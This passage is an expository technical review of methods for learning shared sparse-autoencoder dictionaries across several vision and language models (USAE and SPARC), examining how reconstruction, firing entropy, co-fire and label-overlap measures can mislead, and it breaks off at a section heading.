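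To measure cross-reconstruction, Ognev and colleagues rescale the source model's code before decoding so that it matches the size of the target model's own encoding of the same text. A researcher who ran only the source model would not have this information about the target. When Ognev and colleagues instead used a fixed scale for each model in an earlier experiment, their own dictionary's cross-reconstruction score fell from 0.60 to 0.55. USAE's score of 0.64 would probably also be somewhat lower with a fixed scale.

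Training budget matters at least as much. Ognev and colleagues reimplemented USAE and trained it on 3.9 million text positions. Its mean self-reconstruction score was 0.60 after 8 passes over the data, 0.73 after 32 and 0.76 after 64. Progress is slow because of the random draw. With four models, each encoder and dictionary is updated on only a quarter of the steps, so 8 passes give it about as many updates as 2 passes would give a dedicated SAE. Anyone comparing the two after equal passes can easily mistake insufficient training for a drawback of sharing.

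The language models may also be easier to reconstruct from one another because all four learned to predict the next token of text, while the three vision models each had a different training task. This could account for much of the gap between 0.64 and 0.20, but the two evaluations differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap comes from the training tasks.

### Ceiling, rival and floor

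A dedicated SAE's R² on the same activations serves as the ceiling for self-reconstruction. An R² of 0.6 is poor if that ceiling is 0.9, but excellent if it is 0.62. For a fair comparison, the dedicated SAE needs the same number of latents and the same K as the universal SAE, and enough training for its R² to level off.

On the language models, dedicated SAEs averaged 0.83. USAE reached 91% of that score after 64 passes, but would have reached only 73% after 8. In Zhu and Luo's experiment, USAE scored 0.61, which is 86% of the dedicated SAE's 0.71. If the original appendix scores are for self-reconstruction, the corresponding percentages range from about 84% for ViT to 96% for DINOv2. These percentages are much closer to each other than the raw scores are, and they suggest that sharing the list of latents loses roughly a tenth of the explained variance once training is adequate.

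A direct affine map is a better reference for cross-reconstruction than a dedicated SAE. The dedicated SAE has access to the target's activation, while cross-reconstruction is limited by how much of that activation the source can predict. The affine map, a matrix multiplication plus an offset, is fitted to convert the source model's raw activations into the target's. It has no latents to interpret, but it estimates how much of the target's activation is linearly predictable. If a USAE reconstructs the target much less accurately than the map, its shared code is losing information that both models have. If it matches the map, the code captures the linear relationship in a form that people can inspect.

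Ognev and colleagues fitted such maps between their language models on 1.7 million positions, with a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. The maps averaged 0.61, compared with 0.64 for USAE. This margin is too small to show much, since the maps did not receive the target's scale. The maps' score does show that these four models are linearly predictable from one another to a considerable degree, even without a shared dictionary. The vision papers compare USAE with other autoencoders instead of with such maps, so a cross-reconstruction score of 0.20 could reflect either weak agreement between the models or a dictionary that misses much of their agreement.

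Predicting the average activation for every input scores zero. This baseline is easy to beat when activations vary a great deal, but it is the right choice for a test of shared features because a constant contains no information about which image or text the models received.

### Returning the reconstruction to the model

R² weights every unit of variance equally, but later layers of the network may depend on some of that variance more than the rest. Suppose an activation has one coordinate with variance 99 that later layers don't use, and another with variance 1 that determines the next word. Reconstructing only the first coordinate gives an R² of 0.99 but loses the information the model needs to predict the next word, while reconstructing only the second leaves the predictions intact with an R² of 0.01.

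Ognev and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. They ran each language model on 160 passages of 256 tokens, replaced the activations at the chosen layer with their reconstructions, and let the remaining layers continue from there. They then measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower values mean better predictions. They compared three conditions: the untouched model, the model with reconstructed activations, and the model with every activation replaced by the average. Cross-entropy recovered is:

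(CE with average − CE with reconstruction) / (CE with average − CE untouched)

A score of 1 means the reconstruction does no net harm to the predictions, and 0 means it is no better than the average. USAE scored 0.925 on average, compared with 0.963 for dedicated SAEs.

Recovered-loss scores make reconstructions look better than they are, because the baseline, replacing a layer's activations with their average, raises the loss so much. As an invented example, suppose the cross-entropy is 2.4 nats for the untouched model, 10.4 with the average and 3.0 with the reconstruction. The recovered share is (10.4 − 3.0)/(10.4 − 2.4), or 0.925. But the reconstruction still raises the cross-entropy by 0.6 nats, which typically reduces the probability of the correct token to 55% of its original value.

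Cross-entropy also depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. If the untouched model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to "Paris", "London" and "Rome", and the altered model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the cross-entropy is the same whenever the next token is "Paris". Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full lists of probabilities and is zero only if they are identical. It is 0.19 in this example. By this measure, USAE disturbs the models almost twice as much as dedicated SAEs do, with an average of 0.515 against 0.274. This is a larger difference than their R² values of 0.76 and 0.83 would suggest.

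The method that explains more variance can recover less cross-entropy. On Qwen3, a crosscoder explained less variance than USAE (0.68 against 0.76) but recovered more cross-entropy (0.942 against 0.925) and had a lower KL divergence. The same happened on Llama-3.2. On Gemma-3, the crosscoder and SPARC both had an R² of about 0.25, but the crosscoder recovered 0.73 of the cross-entropy and SPARC recovered 0.33.

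In the behavioural test, one language model's code can also reconstruct the activations that a second model then uses. Ognev and colleagues tried this with their own dictionary, which recovered 0.94 on average, slightly less than with the second model's own code. They ran the behavioural test on USAE only for self-reconstruction, so there is no behavioural result to set beside its cross-reconstruction score of 0.64.

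For vision models, the nearest equivalent is a classification test by Zhu and Luo. ImageNet classifiers they trained on USAE's reconstructions averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for classifiers trained on randomly projected versions of the original activations. The correct category was among the top five predictions 92% of the time in both cases. The drop in accuracy is small given that the reconstructions miss about 40% of the variance, so much of the missing variance seems unimportant for recognising the object.

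Training a new classifier is a more lenient test than the one for language models, because the classifier can learn to correct systematic distortions in the reconstruction, while the later layers of a frozen model cannot. The original USAE also leaves few later layers to test, because it uses each vision model's last layer. ViT has its own classifier after that layer, but it normally takes the class token as input, which Thasarathan and colleagues removed.

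## Measuring which latents the models share

R² is one number for a whole dictionary, so it cannot identify which latents the models share. A dictionary with a hundred latents that every model uses constantly could have the same cross-reconstruction scores as one with thousands that the models use occasionally. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model used each latent.

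The researchers encoded every patch of ImageNet's validation images three times, once from each model's activations. A latent fires for a model on a patch if its value in that model's code exceeds a threshold. The validation set has 50,000 images of 196 patches each, or about 9.8 million patches, and on each patch a latent can fire for all three models, some of them or none.

### Firing entropy

Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the numbers of patches on which a latent fires for the three models. Dividing each number by their sum gives the shares p₁, p₂ and p₃. The firing entropy measures how evenly the models use the latent:

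Firing entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

A share of zero adds nothing to the sum, and dividing by log 3 keeps the result between 0 and 1.

- If the latent fires equally often for all three models, the entropy is log 3 / log 3 = 1.
- If it fires equally often for two models and never for the third, the entropy is log 2 / log 3 = 0.63.
- If it fires for one model only, the entropy is 0.

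The entropy falls only slightly when a latent fires somewhat unevenly across the models that use it. A latent scores 0.58 if it fires for only two models, twice as often for one as for the other. It scores 0.95 if it fires for all three, twice as often for one as for each of the others. Latents common to two models should therefore cluster just below 0.63, and latents common to all three just below 1.

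Thasarathan and colleagues found that more than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents scored at the top of the scale. There was a second peak near 0.6, and few latents scored between 0 and 0.2. A score near 0.6 doesn't prove that two models share a latent, because a latent that fires 780 times for one model and 110 times for each of the others scores 0.62. But there is no obvious reason for many latents to have that ratio, so the peak more likely comes from latents that two models share.

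On DTD, a dataset of texture photographs, the same dictionary produced a third peak, for latents that fire for only one model. Small counts may have contributed to this peak. A latent that fires once on the whole dataset always scores 0, and one that fires twice can score only 0 or 0.63. Rare latents are more likely to have such low counts on DTD because it is much smaller than ImageNet's validation set.

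### Co-fire proportion

Firing entropy depends only on how many times a latent fires for each model. A latent could fire for ViT on 1,000 patches of dogs, for SigLIP on 1,000 patches of grass and for DINOv2 on 1,000 patches of sky, and its entropy would still be 1. A "dog" label based on ViT's patches would be wrong for the other two models.

Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also count co-fires, the patches on which a latent fires for all three models at once. If C is the number of co-fires, the co-fire proportion for model i is:

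Co-fire proportion = C / Fᵢ

It measures how often the latent is also active in both other models when it is active in one. The invented counts below show how the two measures differ.

| Fires for ViT | Fires for SigLIP | Fires for DINOv2 | Co-fires | Firing entropy | Co-fire proportions (ViT, SigLIP, DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
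| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 0.79 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0, undefined |

In the last row, the latent could fire on the same 1,000 patches for ViT and SigLIP, and the co-fire proportion would still be 0 because the latent never fires for DINOv2. The measure counts only patches where the latent fires for all the models, so it misses overlap between just two of them.

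For each model, Thasarathan and colleagues plotted the co-fire proportions of the 1,000 latents that contribute most to its reconstructions. Roughly the first 100 co-fire 50% to 80% of the time, although the plot's caption gives 60% to 80% for the first 200. After that the proportion declines gradually, with no sharp boundary between shared and unshared latents.

Chance is unlikely to explain the high values. If a latent fired independently in each model, its expected co-fire proportion for one model would be the product of its firing rates in the other two. For a latent that fires on 1% of patches in every model, that is 0.01%. To reach 60% by chance, a latent would have to fire on about 77% of patches in every model, and TopK allows few such latents. However, training rewarded this agreement between models.

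The most important latents respond to colours such as yellow and blue, thin wiry objects, and foreground shapes against a background, such as birds against the sky. Others respond to dogs' faces without the eyes, bolts of metal or rubber, open animal jaws, and the faces of animals in a group. The jaw latent also fires on human jaws in the celebrity photographs of CelebA. The researchers could not interpret a small percentage of latents.

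The average co-fire proportion was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.34 for SigLIP and 0.33 for ViT. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to suggest that SigLIP and ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. The measure is weak evidence for this, because every co-fire also involves DINOv2. By definition, all three models have the same number of co-fires. If every code had exactly K active latents, they would also have the same total number of fires, so co-fires would make up the same share of each model's fires across the whole dictionary.

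The averages can still differ because of how each model distributes its remaining fires. DINOv2 may spread them over many latents, while SigLIP and ViT concentrate theirs in a few. Counting co-fires for each pair of models would show directly which two have the most in common.

### Energy and the effect of frequency

The ranking of latents by importance uses a quantity called energy. Let z̄ be a latent's average value over all patches, including the zeros, and let D be its direction in one model's dictionary. Then:

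Energy = ‖z̄D‖²

A latent has high energy if it contributes a lot to the average reconstruction. This is a narrow measure of importance, because R² measures only departures from the average. For example, suppose two latents have directions of length 1. One has the value 1 on every patch, so its energy is 1 but its variance is 0. The other has the value 10 on 1% of patches and 0 elsewhere, so its energy is only 0.01 but its variance is 0.99. Energy therefore favours latents that are active often over latents that are active rarely but strongly.

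The number of co-fires correlated with energy at 0.63 across all latents and at 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 co-fires. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important latents are also highly universal.

Firing frequency alone could produce much of this correlation, because it raises both quantities. Suppose two latents each have a direction of length 1, a value of 2 whenever they fire, and a co-fire proportion of 0.3. The first fires on 1% of a million patches and the second on 10%.

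| Firing rate | Co-fires | Average value | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The models agree equally well about both latents, but the second has ten times as many co-fires and a hundred times as much energy.

A simple model illustrates the size of the effect. On a logarithmic scale, the number of co-fires is the firing rate plus the co-fire proportion, up to a constant, and energy is twice the sum of the firing rate and the latent's strength when active. Assume that firing rate, co-fire proportion and strength vary independently across latents, so that important latents are no more universal than others. If co-fire proportion and strength each have a standard deviation three quarters that of the firing rate on this scale, the correlation between co-fires and energy is 0.64. If their standard deviations are a third that of the firing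 rate, it is 0.90. These values are very close to the published ones. The published correlations are therefore weak evidence of a link between importance and universality, although the model does not prove that firing rate explains them.

The threshold of 1,000 co-fires makes the higher correlation harder to interpret because it removes latents that fire often for one or two models but rarely for all three. These are the latents that could be important without being universal.

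The decline in co-fire proportion from the top of the energy ranking is better evidence, because the proportion accounts for how often each latent fires. A direct test would compare shared and unshared latents that fire equally often. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a related question. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and compared latents that reappeared in nearly every SAE with those that reappeared in almost none.

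The recurring latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the others on 0.18%, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four non-recurring latents for every recurring one to balance the amount of activity removed. Removing the recurring latents still damaged the reconstruction far more. Frequency did not fully explain the difference in importance, and the same may be true of latents shared between models.

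### Comparison with dedicated SAEs

Thasarathan and colleagues also tested whether an SAE trained on one model alone would find the same latents as joint training. For each model, the joint dictionary and the single-model dictionary have directions in the same activation space, so the researchers paired these directions with the Hungarian algorithm. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.5.

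| Model | Pairs with a cosine above 0.5 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 38% | 0.41 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.36 |
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0% | 0.13 |

The area under the curve summarises the distribution of cosines and should equal their average. All three models score well above random vectors with the same mean and variance as each model's own dictionary, so the USAE recovers some of what dedicated SAEs find. Most latents have no match, and Thasarathan and colleagues infer from this that joint training discovers shared concepts that may not emerge when each model has its own SAE.

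Random vectors are too weak a baseline for this second conclusion, because they show only how much two dictionaries would agree by chance. The relevant baseline is how much two dedicated SAEs for the same model agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They compared both encoder weights and dictionary directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both comparisons gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

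On a layer of Pythia-160M, the two SAEs had 32,768 latents each and shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, they shared 30%. The unshared latents were often meaningful. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer, often non-English words. If joint training had produced the country-name latent, its absence from a dedicated SAE could easily have been mistaken for evidence that joint training had discovered a new feature.

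*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison because it measures how much SAEs for vision models change when they are retrained with different seeds. For TopK SAEs with 2,000 latents on DINOv2, the average cosine after one-to-one matching was 0.54, compared with 0.36 between the USAE and a dedicated SAE. Agreement therefore falls short of perfect by 0.46 when only the seed changes and by 0.64 for the USAE, which suggests that the seed accounts for most of the USAE's mismatch. The gap between the two averages would probably be smaller if the dictionaries were the same size, because the USAE has about three times as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries grow.

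Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs per model, each from a different seed, on the eleventh of twelve layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each SAE had 6,144 latents, the same number as the USAE. About half of the sampled latents had a partner in another seed's SAE with cosines above 0.7 for both encoder weights and dictionary directions. The USAE matched only about a quarter of its latents for these two models, by an easier test. This suggests that joint training has a real effect, but its size is uncertain because Li's SAEs used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Fel and colleagues found that SAEs with such a penalty agree better across seeds, with an average cosine of 0.71 on DINOv2.

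| SAEs that differ only in seed | Latents | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, TopK | 2,000 | Average cosine of directions | 0.54 |
| DINOv2, sparsity penalty | 6,144 | Both cosines above 0.7 | 51% |
| SigLIP, sparsity penalty | 6,144 | Both cosines above 0.7 | 52% |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 32,768 | Both cosines at least 0.7, same partner | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, TopK | 131,072 | Both cosines at least 0.7, same partner | 30% |

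Even if joint training changes the dictionary more than a new seed does, an unmatched latent may not represent anything new, because two dictionaries can divide the same part of the activation space differently. Suppose a dedicated SAE has four latents along the axes of a four-dimensional space, while the USAE has the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no pair exceeds the threshold, yet both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where latents that did not reappear in other SAEs still belonged to a region of the activation space that did.

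Dictionary size may also explain why a dedicated SAE misses a feature that joint training finds. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that an SAE of limited size learns the most prevalent features and that larger SAEs add rarer ones. In their experiments on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents from SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. On this theory, a dedicated SAE with 6,144 latents might miss a feature because it is not prevalent enough in that one model. Joint training would favour the feature if three models use it, but a larger dedicated SAE might find it too.

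SAEs also miss features because training is imperfect. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 768-dimensional activations from known directions, so they could check the learned dictionary against them. When there were about 6,000 true directions, roughly the size of the USAE's dictionary, a TopK SAE recovered them with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but with about 9,000 the average fell to 0.23. All directions were equally frequent in these tests. Recovery generally got worse when some were much rarer than others, as in natural data. A feature's absence from one dedicated SAE is therefore weak evidence that separate training cannot find it.

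The paper's appendix gives a further reason for caution, because the most widely shared latents are also the ones that dedicated SAEs are most likely to find. For the 1,000 latents with the most co-fires, the average cosine similarity with dedicated SAEs was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP, all higher than for the dictionary as a whole. Firing frequency may also explain this, since Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fire most often tend to be shared across all seeds.

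To isolate the effect of joint training, a researcher would need to train several dedicated SAEs per model with the same number of latents and the same K as the USAE. A USAE latent missing from all of them would not be remarkable by itself, because when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. The researcher would also need to check whether the USAE has more such latents than another dedicated SAE would. Without that comparison, the data so far support the claim that joint training changes the dictionary, but they don't show that it finds shared features that separate training misses.

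Similar directions also don't show that two matched latents do the same thing in the model. To test this, Li removed one latent's contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers, and then did the same with its partner from another seed. Li counted the two removals as equivalent if the difference between their effects was at most half the size of the first effect. On SigLIP, 1,057 of the 1,338 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 passed, but none of the 1,222 weaker pairs did. Many of the USAE's matches with cosines just above 0.5 would probably fail this test.

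### Latents that fire for one model only

Some latents with low firing entropy fire almost exclusively for one model. Thasarathan and colleagues illustrate them with examples from DINOv2 and SigLIP.

The example latents for DINOv2 concern three-dimensional space. Some respond to depth and perspective cues, in foreground objects or in the background. Others respond to corners, the top face of a box-shaped object, or the brim of a dome. On their project page, Thasarathan and colleagues also mention latents for viewing orientation.

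SigLIP's examples connect objects with printed symbols. One latent fires on star shapes and on the word "star", or even a few of its letters, printed on bottle caps and signs. Another fires on musical instruments and written music notes, and a third on the letter C. The USAE never received activations from SigLIP's text encoder, so the image encoder itself must have learned to associate objects with symbols. This fits its training on captioned pictures, since captions often include words visible in the picture.

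The cause of the DINOv2 examples is harder to identify. Training a model to match different crops of the same picture might encourage it to represent spatial layout, but comparing these three models can't test this, because they differ in much more than their training task.

The examples were chosen for display, and the entropy scores suggest that latents exclusive to one model are rare in this dictionary. The examples are a good source of hypotheses about how the models differ, but ViT may represent depth with other latents, and the way the autoencoder trains and selects its latents can also make a latent look exclusive to one model.

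### Coordinated activation maximisation

The images that activate a latent most strongly do not always reveal which part of their content matters. Activation maximisation instead creates an artificial image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. With a USAE, researchers can do this for the same latent in every model, a procedure that Thasarathan and colleagues call coordinated activation maximisation:

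1. Choose a latent, such as latent 17.
2. Start with an image for one of the models.
3. Run the image through that model and its USAE encoder, and read off the value of latent 17.
4. Compute how a small change in each part of the image would affect this value.
5. Adjust the image to increase the value, and repeat steps 3 to 5 many times.
6. Do the same for the other models, and compare the finished images.

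For each model i, the procedure looks for the image x that maximises:

Zᵢ(x) − λR(x)

Here Zᵢ(x) is the latent's value, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets its strength. Without a restraint like this, the procedure tends to produce noise-like patterns that activate the latent but that people can't interpret. The researchers followed MACO, an existing method that treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. MACO shifts the waves but keeps their strengths fixed, which prevents fine-grained noise from dominating the image.

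The models do not interact during this process, and only the choice of latent is coordinated.

The resulting images showed recognisable curves, crosses, round objects, keypads and objects seen from above. DINOv2's images showed simple and intermediate patterns at a much larger scale than the other models' images did. SigLIP's image for the star latent contained star shapes and printed text.

One latent was active on grass in real photographs and seemed to represent brown grass, but some of the models' artificial images for it also contained birds. The latent may respond partly to animals that often appear on grass, which the photographs alone did not suggest. A label based on one model's top images could therefore be too narrow, even if the latent fires on the same patches in every model.

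Differences between the artificial images may come from the vision models or from their USAE encoders, since each image depends on both. Repeating the procedure with a second USAE trained from another seed would show which differences persist.

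## Making all models select the same latents

In a USAE, each model selects its active latents separately (solo selection), so ViT may encode a patch with latents 2 and 4 while DINOv2 uses latents 1 and 3. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues designed SPARC (Sparse Autoencoders for Aligned Representation of Concepts) to prevent this by having the models select the active latents together (joint selection).

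### Global TopK and the pairwise loss

SPARC still has a separate encoder and dictionary for each model. Model i's encoder gives every latent a score, where cᵢ is a second learned offset with one number per latent:

hᵢ = Wᵢ(Aᵢ − bᵢ) + cᵢ

The next step, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call Global TopK, adds up the scores of all M models and picks one set of latents, S, for all of them:

S = the K latents with the largest values of h₁ + h₂ + … + h_M

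Each model's code then contains that model's own scores for the latents in S, with negative scores set to zero:

Zᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ) for latents in S, and 0 for all others

The second change is to the loss. At every step, SPARC decodes every model's code into every model's space. Leaving out the offset that the decoder adds back, the loss is:

Σᵢ E(Aᵢ, ZᵢDᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ E(Aⱼ, ZᵢDⱼ)

E is a squared error normalised for the size of the target's activations. The first sum covers self-reconstruction, and the second covers every ordered pair of different models. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments, because larger values made self-reconstruction worse without helping cross-reconstruction much.

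Suppose models P and Q share four latents and K is 2.

| Latent | P's score | Q's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Separately, P would select latents 1 and 2 and Q would select 3 and 4, so their codes would share no active latents. Together they select 2 and 3, which makes P's code (0, 2.5, 2, 0) and Q's (0, 2, 2.5, 0). The values remain separate, so a researcher can still compare how strongly each model activates a latent. But each code now omits the latent its model scored highest, which will usually make that model's self-reconstruction worse.

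The plain sum also depends on scale. If P's scores were ten times as large, the sums would be 29, 27, 22.5 and −7, and the latents with P's highest scores would be selected regardless of Q's scores. Joint selection also doesn't fully guarantee that both models have the same active latents. If P scored latent 1 at 6 instead of 3, its sum would be 5 and both models would select it, but Q's negative score would still become zero, so the latent would be active only for P.

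Decoding every code into every space was practical with stored activations, one per image or caption. Training took under 25 minutes for three models on one Nvidia H100 processor, and about two hours for ten.

### The Open Images experiment

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, with captions for the text encoder. The three models were DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. The dictionary had 8,192 latents and K was 64. For comparison, they also trained a USAE of the same size and three variants of SPARC. One variant lacked joint selection, one lacked the cross-reconstruction loss, and one lacked both, which amounts to training three unrelated SAEs.

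| Method | Latents alive for all three models | Label-profile Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| Joint selection, no cross loss | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Solo selection, cross loss | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Solo selection, no cross loss | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| USAE | 45.3% | 0.22 |

In SPARC, every latent was either alive for all three models or dead for all three. In the USAE, 33.6% of latents were alive for two models and 17.7% for one. The share of dead latents also differed between models, at 39% for CLIP's text encoder and 9% for DINOv2.

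A latent that is alive for every model may still mean something different in each. The three unrelated SAEs scored 85.7%, slightly more than SPARC, even though latents with the same number in different SAEs correspond only by chance. The measure can identify latents that some model never uses, but it doesn't show whether a latent means the same thing in every model.

The label-profile Jaccard similarity measures agreement more directly. For each latent and each model, the researchers took the 50 test images with the highest values and counted their Open Images labels. To compare two models, they added up the smaller count for each label and divided by the sum of the larger counts, so identical profiles score 1. If one model's top images include 40 labelled "dog" and 10 labelled "ball", and the other's include 30 labelled "dog" and 20 labelled "cat", the similarity is 30/(40 + 10 + 20), or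 0.43.

The three unrelated SAEs score 0.17, which is a sensible floor, and USAE scores barely higher, at 0.22, probably in part because of dead latents. The averages cover all 8,192 latents, and SPARC's published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.35, as one would expect if dead latents counted as 0 and live ones averaged 0.95. If dead latents did count as 0, USAE's score for pairs of models that both use a latent is about 0.38, against 0.18 for unrelated SAEs. This is also the USAE that failed to reconstruct DINOv2, so a better-trained one might score higher.

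The R² scores give the same ranking. SPARC averaged 0.69 for self-reconstruction and 0.51 for cross-reconstruction, and no pair failed.

| Reconstructed activations | Code from CLIP image | Code from CLIP text | Code from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image | 0.663 | 0.513 | 0.556 |
| CLIP text | 0.526 | 0.725 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.407 | 0.690 |

Zhu and Luo also trained SPARC on the three vision models of the original USAE experiment. SPARC scored higher than USAE on cross-reconstruction (0.41 against 0.20) but lower on self-reconstruction (0.55 against 0.61).

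### The cost of a common choice

In Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' ablations, joint selection raised the self-reconstruction error by 0.03 to 0.06 and lowered the cross-reconstruction error by 0.044 to 0.156, with all else equal. The improvement in cross-reconstruction grew with dictionary size. With solo selection, a larger dictionary made cross-reconstruction worse, presumably because the models had more ways to select different latents.

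Making models select the same latents worsens reconstruction more when the models have less in common. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained one SPARC dictionary on five image encoders, one on five text encoders and one on all ten. The image encoders' average self-reconstruction score was 0.65 with the image-only dictionary and 0.48 with the combined one. The text encoders' average fell only from 0.79 to 0.75. A photograph contains many details that its caption omits, and only 64 latents can be selected at once, so latents for those details can be displaced by latents that are strongly active in the five text encoders.

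Joint selection does not guarantee a working dictionary either. When the three models were DINOv2, ViT and Swin, another image transformer, SPARC scored −1.57 at reconstructing Swin from its own activations and as low as −1.85 at reconstructing it from the other models' activations. The USAE scored between 0.07 and 0.15 on the same target. In the dictionary for five image encoders, SPARC scored 0.58 at reconstructing Swin, so the failure depends on the combination of models or on the particular training run.

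Making all models select the same latents could also make individual latents less informative. To test this, the researchers measured how well the single best latent for each of 432 Open Images labels predicted whether an image had that label, using only whether the latent was active. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and lower is better.

| Method | CLIP image | CLIP text | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
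| SPARC | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.541 |
| Joint selection, no cross loss | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Solo selection, cross loss | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Solo selection, no cross loss | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| USAE | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.649 |

SPARC did worse than all three of its variants on every model, though the differences were small for CLIP's image encoder. It did much better than the USAE. SPARC's latents were also purer than the USAE's. Among the ten images that most strongly activated a DINOv2 latent, an average of 80% had the same label, compared with 64% for the USAE. Joint selection complicates that comparison, because a caption that names the object helps determine which latents are used in DINOv2's code.

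The segmentation test used the shared dictionary to locate named objects in photographs with DINOv2, which was trained without text and so cannot normally be searched with a word. A researcher can encode a class name such as "cat" with CLIP's text encoder, multiply that code by DINOv2's code for a photograph, and trace which parts of the photograph contribute to the product. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared the resulting heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines from MS-COCO, another collection of captioned photographs. Their score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either shape, averaged over classes.

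SPARC scored 0.143 with joint selection and 0.129 with solo selection, and the USAE scored 0.100. CLIP's image and text encoders scored 0.157 without any dictionary, and DETR, a dedicated object detector, scored 0.305. SPARC therefore lets DINOv2 locate a named object nearly as well as CLIP does, but only crudely. For a photograph of a bedroom, the queries "wall", "lamps" and "pillows" produced almost the same heatmap, centred on the bed, while CLIP's heatmaps moved with the query.

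### How the target helps to reconstruct itself

Under joint selection, the target model's scores for the latents help determine which ones appear in the source model's code. The cross-reconstruction score therefore doesn't measure what it is meant to measure, which is how much information the source's activation contains about the target's.

An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose Q's activation is (1, 0) for half of the inputs and (0, 1) for the other half, and Q's dictionary has these two directions. P's activation is the same for every input, so it carries no information about which kind of input P has received. P's encoder always scores both latents 1, while Q's encoder scores the correct latent 1 and the other 0. With K = 1, the summed scores are (2, 1) or (1, 2), so joint selection always picks the correct latent. P's code is then (1, 0) or (0, 1), exactly matching Q's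 activation, so the cross-reconstruction R² is 1.

All of the information came from Q. If P selected alone, it would have to break the tie the same way every time, so the reconstruction would always be, say, (1, 0), and R² would be −1.

In the Open Images experiment, the choice of 64 latents out of 8,192 can carry up to about 535 bits, not counting the latents' values. The actual leak is surely far smaller than in the toy case, because a real source model also contributes information and the choice depends on three models. But SPARC's average of 0.51 is still an upper estimate of how well one model predicts another, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published no solo scores for the same dictionary. If Zhu and Luo also evaluated SPARC with joint selection, their 0.41 is an upper estimate too. USAE's cross-reconstruction scores don't have this leak, because its codes come from the source model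 alone.

Joint selection also raises the Jaccard scores. A latent can be active only on images for which the group selected it, so all three models draw their top 50 images from the same pool. If that pool held exactly 50 images, and all three models gave the latent positive values on them, the three lists would be identical and the score would be 1, even if the values differed. The average live latent in SPARC has a pool of about 1,000 images, so the lists can still differ. But if most images in the pool contain dogs, any 50 of them will have a similar label profile. This is probably why joint selection reached 0.73 without any loss term that rewards agreement between codes.

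A retrieval test in the paper's appendix seems to avoid the problem. The task is to take one model's code for an item and find the matching item among another model's codes. If the latents had been selected jointly, the two codes of a matching pair would have nearly the same active latents, and the task would be almost trivial. Recall was far from perfect, so the researchers very likely computed each code from one model alone. The figures below show the share of queries for which the correct match came first, using dictionaries trained on MS-COCO.

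| Method | CLIP image to DINOv2 | CLIP image to CLIP text |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 76% | 42% |
| Joint selection, no cross loss | 26% | 18% |
| Solo selection, cross loss | 69% | 37% |
| Solo selection, no cross loss | 0% | 0% |

Here the cross-reconstruction loss matters more than joint selection, whereas joint selection mattered more for the Jaccard results. SPARC is still slightly better overall than the other three methods. On Open Images, SPARC was slightly worse than the solo variant at matching CLIP images to DINOv2 (35% against 37%), but better at matching images to captions, where all the methods did poorly.

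### A retest with each model choosing alone

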